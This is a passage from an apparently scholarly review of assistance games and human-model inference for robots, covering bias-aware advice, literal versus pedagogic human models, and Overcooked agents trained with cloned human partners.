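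A designer can write teaching into the model, for example by assuming an Alice who always takes out the peeler for apple pie, but this only replaces one fixed habit with another. The model still leaves out how she learns what the robot responds to, and the robot can't plan to make itself easier to teach. Research that measures against the joint optimum, such as the work of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues on repeated games, at least counts the missing points as a loss. An assistance problem doesn't count them, because a robot that plays the best response to π_H gets a perfect score.

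### Planning over several human models

De Peuter and Kaski keep the fixed-policy setup but no longer assume that the designer knows the policy. They observe that earlier work on assistance treats everything that determines the person's behaviour as known, except for her reward function. Their assistant also starts out uncertain about her biases. If ψ stands for those biases, the robot's belief covers both unknowns:

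b′(θ, ψ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, a_R; θ, ψ) × b(θ, ψ).

Suppose the pie robot thinks Alice is equally likely to use the peeler only for pies or for potatoes too. When she takes it out, the probability that she wants apple rises to 78%, which is too low for the robot to skip asking her. In fact, it will ask every evening until it knows her better, and earn 9. This is 0.18 less than it could have earned if she never peels potatoes, and 1.4 more than it would have earned by wrongly assuming that she never does. The robot also learns about her habits from her answers. If she takes out the peeler and then asks for blueberry, the probability that she peels potatoes rises to 89%, and the robot will give the peeler less weight next time.

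De Peuter and Kaski's assistant mostly gives advice of the form "have you considered doing this?" In their model, the person first picks an action by a noisy rule like the Boltzmann-rational one. She then considers the suggestion and is more likely to switch the better it looks to her. The assistant plans its advice with a tree search. Each pass of the search samples one possible combination of goal and biases from the assistant's belief and simulates a person who has them, so the plan accounts for what the assistant would learn from her response to each suggestion. It would learn little from advice she would accept whatever her goal and biases were.

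They tested this on simulated people with two tasks. In one, the person plans a day trip by choosing among 100 places to visit. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding anywhere more than 500 metres from their current route. The assistant that inferred whether a person had this bias significantly outperformed versions that assumed everyone or no one had it, after 11 interactions. In the other task, the person decides how much of three products to make each day while being too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. Over 20 runs of 50 steps, the average total rewards were:

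| Help given | Total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Watch the person, infer her reward function and biases, then take over (IRL) | 165.6 |
| Take over, but hand back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Advice, plus acting directly when confident | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Take over, knowing the true reward function | 187.6 |

The third row represents the approaches of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues, modified to also infer biases. This method keeps learning while it acts, which should give it an advantage over the IRL row, but the two scores are well within each other's margin of error (about 9 points each), and the IRL score is the best of several settings. The large gain came from leaving the decisions to the person. De Peuter and Kaski think this is mainly because she ignores bad advice, whereas a bad action by the robot takes effect. Advice therefore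 protects against errors in the robot's beliefs only if she is good at rejecting bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski add that some biases could lead a person to follow bad advice, and that a very accurate model of her biases could help an assistant exploit them.

A set of possible models is still mathematically a fixed human policy. The designer has added ψ to the hidden state alongside θ, but each possible Alice's policy still doesn't depend on the robot's. The robot can learn which Alice it is working with only if she is in the set. Both versions of Alice above answer questions truthfully. If the real Alice is tired and says "apple" 30% of the time when she wants something else, the robot that always asks drops from 9 points to 7.5, and each time she does this it becomes certain that she wants apple.

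De Peuter and Kaski's experiments don't measure this kind of failure. Their simulated people followed the same family of models that the assistant used, and only the reward function was slightly misspecified. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they didn't test errors in the model of the person, and that a perfect model of something as complex as a human is unlikely.

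## Teaching by demonstration and the risk of assuming a teacher

When a person walks across a lawn, a robot watching her can conclude that the grass is safe to walk on. If she takes the pavement instead, the robot's conclusion should depend on whether she was trying to teach it. If she was, she would have crossed the grass if it were safe, so her detour is strong evidence that the grass is off limits, but if she was just walking home, she might have taken the pavement for no reason at all.

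A designer who fixes a model of the human therefore has to decide whether that human is teaching the robot. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake does more damage and concluded that a designer in doubt should assume the human isn't teaching. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied that a robot built on that assumption can leave the human with no way to correct it.

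### What people do when someone asks them to teach

Most of the evidence comes from one small online game. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to move a marker across a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gave eight possible reward functions, and every player faced all eight.

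The researchers told everyone which colours were safe and paid two cents a point. They told half the players that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as well. The researchers dropped two people with missing data, leaving 29 players in each group.

Players in the first group took efficient routes to the goal. Those with an audience wandered over several kinds of safe tile, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group. The two groups earned about the same number of points (p = 0.80).

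Ho and colleagues model this as a teacher who chooses a demonstration j for a reward function R with probability

P_show(j | R) ∝ P_observe(R | j)^α,

where P_observe is the belief that a literal observer would form after seeing j, and a higher α means a more careful teacher. The idea comes from work on teaching with examples. Someone explaining "even numbers" does better with 2, 18 and 202 than with 2, 2 and 2, although a random draw of even numbers would produce either set equally often.

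Maximum-likelihood IRL picks the reward weights that make the observed behaviour most probable, without assuming that the demonstrator is teaching. When the researchers ran it on both sets of demonstrations, it still came closer to the true weights with those from the teachers. An unnecessary step onto an orange tile is good evidence that orange is safe, whatever the demonstrator's reason for taking it.

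In a simpler version of the game, players headed for one of three possible goals. Reaching the goal revealed which one it was, yet players with an audience still took the more informative route more often (an average of 1.82 times out of 3, against 1.05 for players without an audience). People do act differently when they have a reason to teach, but whether a robot should rely on this is a separate question.

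### Ranking four pairs of players

Milli and Dragan answer it with a short proof about common-payoff games. Their payoff U can be the reward that the human and robot earn or the accuracy of the robot's guess about the goal. They define four policies, each built on the one before:

- The literal human H0 pursues her goal and ignores the robot.
- The literal robot R0 plays a best response to H0.
- The pedagogic human H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does.
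- The pragmatic robot R1, which they call the pedagogic robot, plays a best response to H1.

In the office-supplies game, R0 is the IRL robot, and H1 could be the human who makes one of each item to show that she wants an even batch. Milli and Dragan require only that H1 do better than the literal human, not that she be a best response, so H1 can also be someone who teaches imperfectly.

The four payoffs then always stand in this order:

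U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R1 is a best response to H1, so no other robot, including R0, does better with her.
2. H1 improves on H0 when the robot is R0.
3. R0 is a best response to H0, so R1 can't do better with her than R0 does.

The second and fourth terms are the two mismatches. In any common-payoff game, interpreting a teacher's actions literally is never worse than interpreting a literal person's actions as teaching. The same argument applies further up the chain, with H_k as the literal human and H_(k+1) as the pedagogic one.

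Milli and Dragan's lawn example shows how each mismatch goes wrong. Suppose the grass is equally likely to be fine to walk on or off limits. If it is fine, a literal human picks grass or pavement at random, while a teacher always picks the grass. If it is off limits, both keep to the pavement. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal robot gives a probability of 1/3 to the grass being fine, while a pragmatic robot gives it zero.

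Now add some invented stakes. The robot has to get past the lawn later, and crossing it earns 3 points if the grass is fine and loses 1 if it isn't, while going round earns nothing. At a probability of 1/3, crossing is worth 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3 of a point, so the literal robot crosses whatever it has seen. The average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1.5 |
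| Literal human | 1 | 0.75 |

When the human is teaching, the literal robot infers too little from her path and tramples grass that she carefully avoided. The pragmatic robot makes the opposite mistake with a literal human, avoiding a lawn that is fine to walk on because she happened to take the pavement. The payoffs are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.75, which follows the order established by the proof.

### What the ranking leaves undecided

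The two mismatches are a teacher paired with a literal robot and a literal person paired with a pragmatic robot. A designer can't choose between them, because she chooses only the robot and not the person it will work with.

Suppose the four payoffs are 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, in the order of the ranking, and a share q of the robot's users teach. The pragmatic robot earns q + 0.4(1 − q) on average and the literal robot earns 0.8q + 0.7(1 − q):

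| Share of people who teach | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The pragmatic robot does better than the literal robot when more than 60% of people teach. In general, let L = U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1) be what it loses relative to the literal robot when the human is literal, and let G = U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0) be what it gains when the human teaches. The pragmatic robot is better when q, the proportion of people who teach, is above L/(L + G). Here L is 0.3 and G is 0.2. In the lawn example the threshold is 1/3, and it would be different with other stakes. The proof shows that L and G are never negative, but not which is larger.

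It does support a more cautious recommendation. Each robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal human, so the literal human is the worst case for both, and in that case the literal robot does better (0.7 against 0.4). A designer who knows nothing about q and cares only about the worst case should choose the literal robot. A designer who instead wants to limit the loss from choosing the wrong robot needs to know L and G, and may well choose the other robot.

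A designer could also build a robot that is unsure whether the human is teaching. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes observers who jointly infer what a demonstrator wants and whether she is trying to show it. If the designer has q right, a best response to the mixed population earns at least as much on average as either of the other robots, because it is chosen from a set of policies that includes both of theirs.

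### Two robots and the gridworld players

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the recorded moves of Ho and colleagues' players. They took their models of people from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The literal human is Boltzmann-rational. The pedagogic human is too, but she maximises a modified reward,

r′ = r + κ × (increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function),

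so κ sets how many points she would give up to teach. Each robot starts with a probability of 1/8 for every reward function, updates it after each move using its own model of the human, and finally guesses the most probable one. The score is how often the guess is right.

As predicted, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't asked to teach than the literal robot did with people who were. The pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were asked to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant. In these data the literal robot was at least as accurate as the pragmatic robot with both groups, so a designer would not need to know q to choose between them.

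This breaks the first inequality in the ranking, which can only happen if R1 is not a best response. The pragmatic robot was a best response to a formula for how teachers behave, but the real teachers did not follow it. When Milli and Dragan replaced the players with simulated ones who followed the formula, the pragmatic robot did better with teachers than the other robot, as the theory predicts.

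Their first explanation was that some people told to teach didn't. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of the people who were just playing, but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a group in which only 70.0% followed the pedagogic model, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

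In a second simulation, each person mixed the two styles, making any given move as a teacher with probability α. The single value of α that best fitted the whole group was 0.5, and with everyone at 0.5 the pragmatic robot still got 97% right. When each person had their own estimated α, the robot's accuracy dropped to 90% again. These individual values clustered towards 0 and 1, so the variation between people lowered accuracy more than the average amount of teaching did.

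Milli and Dragan acknowledge that none of this accounts for the result. At 90%, the pragmatic robot is still ahead of the literal one in the simulation. A population where 70% teach seems to be above the threshold for this game, so the pragmatic robot should have won. Real people must depart from the models in some further way that hurts the pragmatic robot more. Milli and Dragan can't say what it is, and their main argument for the literal robot is that it held up better against deviations nobody had thought to model.

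That argument rests on a single game, 58 players and one set of parameters, which Ho and colleagues chose because the simulated paths looked like human ones. Other analyses support the assumption of teaching more. In their 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues tested for each reward function whether the teaching model explained the players' moves significantly better than a model without teaching. It did for seven of the eight reward functions among people asked to teach, and for one among the others.

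They also showed the recorded demonstrations to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. They told some observers that the player knew someone was watching and was trying to show the colours. Watching a real teacher multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, and being told to expect one multiplied them by about 1.14. The second effect is small (p < 0.05), but the researchers found no sign that it depended on whether the player really had been teaching. People who expected a teacher and watched someone who wasn't one did not do worse for it, as the pragmatic robot did. The observers may have taken the instruction less literally than a program does.

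### Why a better predictor can be worse at inference

The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' moves better than the literal model did, but the robot that relied on it guessed their reward functions no better than the robot that relied on the literal model. Milli and Dragan tried to fix this with a more accurate model. A mixture of the two models fitted the teachers' moves far better than either alone, even when the mixture was 99% one model and 1% the other.

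Some of that improvement is easy to get. Suppose the literal model gives a certain move a chance of one in a million and the pedagogic model gives it 1/2. A mixture of 99% literal and 1% pedagogic raises the chance to about 0.005, five thousand times higher, though the model has barely changed. Giving the pragmatic robot the best mixture as its model of the human did not improve its guesses.

Predicting what a person does and inferring what she wants are different tasks. A predictive model gives m(x | θ), the probability of behaviour x from someone with goal θ. To infer θ, the robot needs only the ratios between these probabilities for different goals. Milli and Dragan show in a small example that one model can be better at prediction and worse at inference. There are two goals, equally likely in the robot's prior, and three behaviours. The data consist of nine observations:

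| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times seen with goal 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times seen with goal 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, goal 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, goal 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, goal 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A gives the nine behaviours a joint probability of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, which is four times the (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ that model B gives them. Under both models, x1 can only mean goal 1 and x3 can only mean goal 2, so the robot's inferences differ only for the three cases of x2. Model A considers x2 equally likely under both goals and gives the true goal a probability of 1/2 each time, for a product of (1/2)³ = 1/8. Model B gives goal 1 a probability of 1/3 and goal 2 a probability of 2/3, and the product is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. This is above 1/8, so model B is better at inference. (The paper prints the exponent as 3. That would make the product 8/81, below 1/8,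 and the example would prove nothing.)

In this example, model A matches the observed frequencies exactly. It does worse at inference only because goal 2 appears twice as often as goal 1 in the data, while the robot's prior treats them as equally likely. Model B's error happens to compensate for this mismatch. With a prior of 1/3 on goal 1 and 2/3 on goal 2, model A would also reach 4/27. More generally, a perfect model combined with the correct prior gives the best possible inferences.

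Even when the prior is right, an imperfect model can also predict behaviour better than another and be worse for inferring goals. Suppose two goals are equally likely, people always walk slowly, and a person's first turn points towards their goal 80% of the time. Model C gives slow walking a probability of 1 and a turn towards the goal a probability of 0.5. Model D gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. For ten people, eight of whom turn towards their goals, model C gives the data a probability of 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 and model D gives 0.4⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0000066. The data are about 150 times more likely under model C, but a robot that uses it learns nothing about anyone's goal. Similarly, a model of gridworld players could predict their moves much better by capturing how people tend to wander, without getting any better at distinguishing players for whom orange is safe from those for whom it is dangerous.

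Milli and Dragan mention that one could fit the model to maximise the accuracy of inference directly, but this is harder because the denominator in the formula for the robot's belief sums over all possible goals.

Later work gives some reason to keep improving predictive models anyway. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, begin with a discouraging theorem for continuous actions: for any assumed model and any dataset, there is a true human policy very close to the model that nevertheless leads the robot to badly wrong reward weights. They build this policy by changing what the person does at exactly the observed points, which real people are unlikely to do. If both the model and the true policy satisfy a smoothness condition (strong log-concavity in θ), then on average

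‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred weights, and D is the average KL divergence of the model's action probabilities from the person's. The constant c comes from the smoothness condition, which, roughly, rules out someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla when chocolate gets better.

Refining the human model steadily lowers the bound on the error in the inferred reward, but it need not steadily improve the inferred reward itself, contrary to what Hong and colleagues conclude. With c = 1, cutting D from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the bound from 0.2 to 0.1, but the actual error could still rise from 0.02 to 0.08. The theorem is therefore compatible with Milli and Dragan's example. Under these conditions, a nearly perfect human model is safe, but a modest improvement to a less accurate one may not reduce the error.

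The harm from an error in the model also depends on the kind of error. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people were Boltzmann-rational reduced a robot's accuracy far more than differences between types of irrationality did when the robot knew the type. For instance, a person who looks only four steps ahead may head for a small reward nearby because she can't see a larger one further off, and the robot concludes that the larger one isn't worth much more to her. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) deals with robots that are wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, her choice is the worst, under her true reward, of the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot updates towards the opposite of what she wants. Other errors of this kind do much less harm, so the paper suggests deliberately erring in the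 safer direction. Milli and Dragan's advice to assume a literal human follows the same logic.

### A ceiling on what a literal robot can learn

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac dispute that the literal direction is the safe one. Their argument uses the block game described earlier, in which the human and then the robot each add one block to a stack of two. The human wants either the wide shape (both new blocks at the side) or the mixed shape (one at the side, one on top).

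Let b be the robot's prior probability for wide. The literal robot expects a side block every time if she wants wide and half the time if she wants mixed, so when it sees one, Bayes' rule gives

P(wide | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

With b = 0.25, the robot's belief 2b/(1 + b) is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. It needs a belief above 1/2 to play side, so it puts its block on top, and a human who wants wide has no better move to correct it. The threshold of 1/3 in the cooking section comes from the same formula, since 2b/(1 + b) is above 1/2 only when b is above 1/3.

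| Prior for wide | Highest belief a side block can produce | Robot's next block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | top |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | top |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | top |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | side |

Assuming a more rational human would not raise these figures, because a literal human who wants mixed has no reason to avoid the side.

More generally, if k moves look equally good for her goal to someone working alone, m look equally good for the rival goal, and her move is in both sets, then a perfectly rational human can raise the robot's belief in her goal from a prior of b to at most mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). In the block game, k = 1 and m = 2. If k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing from a move that both goals allow. If the rival goal allowed five moves, her single move would be stronger evidence, and a prior of 0.25 would rise to 0.625. The lawn has the same structure as the block game because pavement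 is the only good option if the grass is off limits and one of two otherwise, so a prior of 1/2 for "off limits" rises to 2/3.

The ceiling applies to a single step. If the human could place a second side block and the robot treated it as a new independent choice, its belief would rise from 0.4 to 0.57 and it would change its decision. A literal robot may recover this way in a long task. In the block game, the robot finishes the shape before the human gets another turn, and the same problem will arise in any task where the robot's next action is hard to undo.

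### One round of best responses

Their remedy is a robot that reasons through four levels before it acts:

1. H0 is the literal human, who acts as if alone.
2. R1 is a literal robot. It reads her moves as H0's and chooses its reply with a little randomness, set by a parameter β_R.
3. H2 is a human who knows she is dealing with R1 and picks the move that leads to the best result with it.
4. R3 reads the human's moves as H2's and plays its best response.

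Only R3 is built, and the other three are steps in its reasoning. All four correspond to Milli and Dragan's H0, R0, H1 and R1, so R3 is their pragmatic robot, R1.

For b = 0.25 and β_R = 1, we can work through the levels with the game's payoffs (+1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one). After a side block, R1 believes in wide with probability 0.4. It values a side reply at 0.8 and a top reply at 1.2, and it plays side about 40% of the time. After a top block it knows she wants mixed, but it still makes a mistake and plays top about 12% of the time. H2 therefore faces these values:

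| She wants | She plays side | She plays top |
|---|---|---|
| wide | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| mixed | 1.20 | 1.76 |

She plays side when she wants wide and top when she wants mixed. Once R3 knows this, it can infer from a side block that she wants wide, and the ceiling no longer applies.

R1's randomness is essential. If R1 always played its best reply, side and top would both earn 0 for a human who wants wide, and both would earn 2 for one who wants mixed. H2 would then be indifferent, and R3 could learn no more from her moves than from H0's. Because R1 sometimes plays a worse reply, she has a reason to prefer one move, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac model her as following that preference perfectly, however slight.

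They call the resulting code a focal point in Schelling's sense, with the literal human's behavior determining which code stands out. The code for the blocks follows from their purpose, so each player can work it out separately. The procedure finds no code in the button game because a literal human has no preference to start from.

### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that H2 and R3 are a joint optimal pair if the game is *action-separable*, which requires two things:

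- For every possible goal, the moves that H2 likes best are different from the ones she likes best for any other goal.
- Signalling is free. For every goal, her signal followed by the robot's best reply earns as much as the pair could have earned if the robot had known the goal from the start.

The first condition means that her move identifies the goal, so R3 becomes certain of it. The second means that the pair then earns as much as a fully informed pair would. No pair of policies can earn more for any goal, so this pair is jointly optimal. Checking the conditions takes a number of steps proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|, which is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 in the block game. The planning problems in the simulated kitchens grow far faster.

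Few of the games discussed so far pass the test. The office-supplies game fails both conditions, because it has a continuum of goals but only three demonstrations, and because signalling slightly lowers the reward. When θ is 0.49, the human could make two staples if the robot already knew θ, and together they would earn 51.02. Asking for the even batch earns them 51. Yet one round of best responses still reaches the joint optimum in this game, as the earlier section showed. Action-separability is sufficient for this but not necessary, and the robot doesn't need to tell θ = 0.1 from θ = 0.2 when it would do the same thing in both cases.

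The gridworld also fails the theorem's condition if a step means a single move, because four directions can't distinguish eight reward functions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the game in which Milli and Dragan found the pragmatic robot inadequate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave moves that suit several goals to future work.

Their experiments are calculations on the block game, with no human participants. They compute the robot's belief in wide after a side block, for different priors b and different values of β_H, the human's rationality. As β_H grows, the literal robot's belief levels off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's approaches 1 at a rate that depends heavily on the prior. With β_R = 1, their formulas put the pragmatic robot's belief above 1/2 once β_H reaches about 1.7 for a prior of 0.25, but about 270 for a prior of 0.01. In the latter case, the human who wants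 mixed gains only 0.017 points by playing top, and R3 has to assume that she would almost never forgo that gain.

A more rational R1 makes the problem worse. At a prior of 0.25 with β_R and β_H both at 10, the pragmatic robot's belief after a side block is only about 0.32, lower than the literal robot's 0.4. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when the prior is below 1/3, β_H has to grow exponentially with β_R to prevent this. Their claim that the robot can be corrected from any starting belief is true in the limit of a perfectly rational human.

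### How far the reply answers the objection

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accept that a pragmatic robot may be more sensitive to a wrong model of the human. Their answer is that, however accurate the model, the pragmatic robot gives her more control over the outcome. In the block game this is true, and averages hide it. Here are the success rates from the cooking section, with a prior of 0.2 for wide, split by what she wants:

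| | She wants wide | She wants mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal robot, either human | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot, literal human | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Pragmatic robot, teaching human | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The literal robot gets its 80% by never building the wide shape. With a literal human, the pragmatic robot does worse on average, as in Milli and Dragan's ranking, but it gives her at least an even chance of getting whichever shape she wants. Whether the pragmatic robot is safer depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the worst outcome is a wasted block, the average is a reasonable guide. But if the unlikely goal is "stop", a robot that can't be told to stop is a much bigger problem than one that sometimes stops by mistake.

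Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe the pragmatic robot as more responsive to the human's cues. In this game, though, it plays side whatever she does, so it helps her for a different reason. After a few games she can see that it always makes the same move, and she can choose accordingly without guessing how it will interpret her. Milli and Dragan come close to this idea in suggesting that robots be made easier for people to teach and that simpler robots might serve better. They expected the literal robot to be the simple one, but in this game the pragmatic robot is simpler.

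The reply does not explain the gridworld result. It assumes that the human plays H2's policy or soon learns to, but the people who were trying to teach in the gridworld did not behave as the model predicted. There is also no evidence yet on how people play the block game, where a person who wants mixed would have to work out that only a top block is safe.

A robot that is unsure whether a person is teaching can weigh both possibilities. In the block game, if a share q of people teach and the rest are literal, a side block raises the robot's belief in wide above 1/2 when q is greater than (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). For b = 0.25, more than a third of people must teach. If the 70.0% figure from the gridworld carried over, which nobody has tested, the robot would accept correction for any prior above about 13%. Below that prior, most side blocks would come from literal people who wanted the mixed shape.

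## Overcooked with human partners

A robot in the kitchens and gridworlds above has to work out both what the person wants and how she will behave. In the video game Overcooked, where chefs cook and serve dishes in awkward kitchens, only her behavior is uncertain, because both players know from the start that they earn the same reward for every soup they deliver. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the game to study how well agents play with people after training.

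Their version of Overcooked is a common-payoff game with no hidden θ, so the robot has no goal to infer and the person has nothing to teach it. If two competent players do badly together, it is because their policies are incompatible. The chain of inequalities from the first section doesn't depend on θ, so it still applies.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a partner's surprising moves do more harm in cooperation than in competition. In their small competitive game, a cautious agent picks the move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if its opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, the agent picks the move that earns 8 with a sensible partner, but it gets 1, the worst outcome in the game, if its partner blunders. So the success of self-play at games like Go doesn't show that self-play will produce good partners.

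### Five kitchens

Two chefs move around a small grid. At each step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever she is facing. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it, for 20 points. Each kitchen poses a different problem:

| Kitchen | What the players have to coordinate |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | sharing a small space without colliding |
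| Asymmetric Advantages | dividing the work so that each does what her side of the kitchen makes easy |
| Coordination Ring | going round a ring in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | passing things across a counter, because neither can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | noticing that passing onions over the counter is faster than carrying them round it |

### Training with copies or with a model of people

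Carroll and colleagues first recorded pairs of people playing together. After discarding incomplete or very poor games, they kept 12 to 17 games for each kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They split the games into two halves and trained a neural network on each half by behaviour cloning, which means learning to predict the recorded player's next action from the state of the game. One network, BC, was the human model that agents could train with. The other, H_Proxy, stood in for a real person when the researchers tested the agents.

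Besides self-play, they tried several ways of making a partner:

- Population-based training has three agents train with one another, and regularly replaces the worst with an altered copy.
- A coupled planner computes a near-optimal plan for both players, makes its own first move, and plans again once it has seen what the partner did.
- A best response to BC treats the cloned player as part of the environment, as the pie-baking robot treats Alice, and trains by reinforcement learning.

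The coupled planner, like self-play, aims for a joint optimum. The researchers also trained a "gold standard" agent directly with H_Proxy. If H_Proxy is the human, then by the chain of inequalities, the self-play agent should score no higher with H_Proxy than the gold standard does, and the gold standard should score no higher than the best possible pair.

The results largely followed this order. Self-play and population-based agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with H_Proxy they struggled to match the BC network, which only imitates people. The best response to BC beat all of these but stayed below the gold standard because BC and H_Proxy behave differently. The one exception to the order was in Asymmetric Advantages, where an agent in one of the two positions, paired with H_Proxy, beat the self-play pair. This can't happen if self-play has found the joint optimum. Carroll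 and colleagues suspect that the other position is hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

The planners could handle only two of the kitchens. The coupled planner did badly with H_Proxy, largely because its plans relied on a partner moving as efficiently as possible, and people are much slower. A planner with the exact H_Proxy model did far better. But a planner that used BC as its model often got stuck in a loop with H_Proxy until the end of the game and earned little or no reward. To make the search feasible, BC and H_Proxy always took their most likely action, so nothing broke the loop.

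### Sixty people

The researchers then recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played in all five kitchens with an agent trained by self-play, by population-based training, or as a best response to BC. The best response beat the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its lead over self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01) was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation.

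Carroll and colleagues think the advantage depended on the quality of the human model. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the cloned players scored well below an average person even when paired with themselves, so the best-response agent had trained with a poor imitation of a human and did less well with people. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one position in Asymmetric Advantages, both the cloning and the reinforcement learning worked, and people scored higher with this agent than with each other. In the other position in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent left most of the hard work to the human.

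In Coordination Ring, self-play agents acted as if everyone would go the same way round, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only the top pot, and would stand waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. The agent trained with BC used both pots. It usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when fetching a soup.

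There are reasons to treat the statistics with caution. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including many in which people mostly got in the agent's way, perhaps to see how it would react. With those games included, the lead over self-play is not significant at the usual threshold (p = .06). The analysis also counts games rather than people, which can make differences look more certain than they are if some people are better players. The researchers improved their training settings after the study and did not rerun it, so the agents in their simulations differ slightly from the ones people played with.

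People can also learn to work around an inflexible partner, which a cloned network cannot do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helped the self-play agents most, making the gap smaller than in simulation.

### How a best response exploits the human model

The recordings show people playing with people. An agent training with BC can try things that no one in the recordings did, and BC's responses are then unreliable. Reinforcement learning maximises reward with BC, so it favours situations where BC responds better for the agent than a person would. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) describes this as an incentive to exploit biases in the model by exploring states unlike those in human play.

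The agent can choose a worse plan even when the model isn't biased overall, as an invented example shows. Suppose the recorded players always use one familiar plan, which earns 6 soups, and the model predicts this correctly. Ten unfamiliar plans would each earn 5 soups with real people, but the model is equally likely to predict 7 or 3 for each. If the errors are independent, the agent chooses an unfamiliar plan unless all ten predictions are too low, which happens once in 1,024 times. It almost always expects 7 soups and gets 5, when the familiar plan would have earned 6.

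The loss of 1 soup is within the 2ε limit from the first section, which is 4 soups here because the largest error ε is 2 soups. The cloned player can match held-out recordings very closely and still be badly wrong in the situations the agent seeks out.

Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people as they play with the current agent, retraining the human model on those games, and repeating the process. The new data would show what people do in the situations the agent creates, but each round would need more players.

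### Starting the human model from a competent player

Yang and colleagues change how the human model behaves where it has no data. Starting a neural network with random weights amounts to assuming that people act at random unless there is data to the contrary. Because people are usually closer to optimal than to random, the researchers first train a self-play agent across many kitchens, copy its weights into the human model, and then adjust them with recordings of human play. The model should then cook sensibly in unfamiliar situations. Another version adjusts only the network's last layer, so the recordings change only how the model turns what it has learned about the game into actions.

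Yang and colleagues tested this with a simulated human, partly fitted to real data. The simulated human had played one game in each of 40 kitchens, and they used half of this data for training. They tested on five other kitchens, chosen from roughly 10^13 possible ones to range from easy to hard. They gave the network the full state of the game, whereas Carroll and colleagues had given BC 64 hand-picked features.

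Two copies of a player trained by ordinary cloning scored zero in all five test kitchens, while cloned models that started from the self-play weights scored much closer to the simulated human. All the cloned models predicted the human's actions about equally well. People stand still about 55% of the time because the game runs fast, so a network can predict their actions well by mostly predicting that they wait, yet never deliver a soup. As in Milli and Dragan's experiments, better prediction did not guarantee a better model for the robot's purpose.

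The best response to the ordinary clone did worse with the simulated human than a self-play agent did, which shows that a human model can be bad enough to make the joint approach the better choice. The best responses to the improved models scored highest in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes only narrowly. Yang and colleagues conclude that, without a good human model, assuming optimal partners works well in Overcooked, where people differ from self-play agents mainly in being slower.

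The experiment measured scores, not how often the agents steered the human model into unfamiliar situations, so it gives only indirect evidence that exploitation fell. The human model also inherits habits from the self-play agent whose weights it starts with. If that agent always passes on the left, the human model may do so wherever the recordings don't correct it. The study involved no real people.

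### Partners trained without human data

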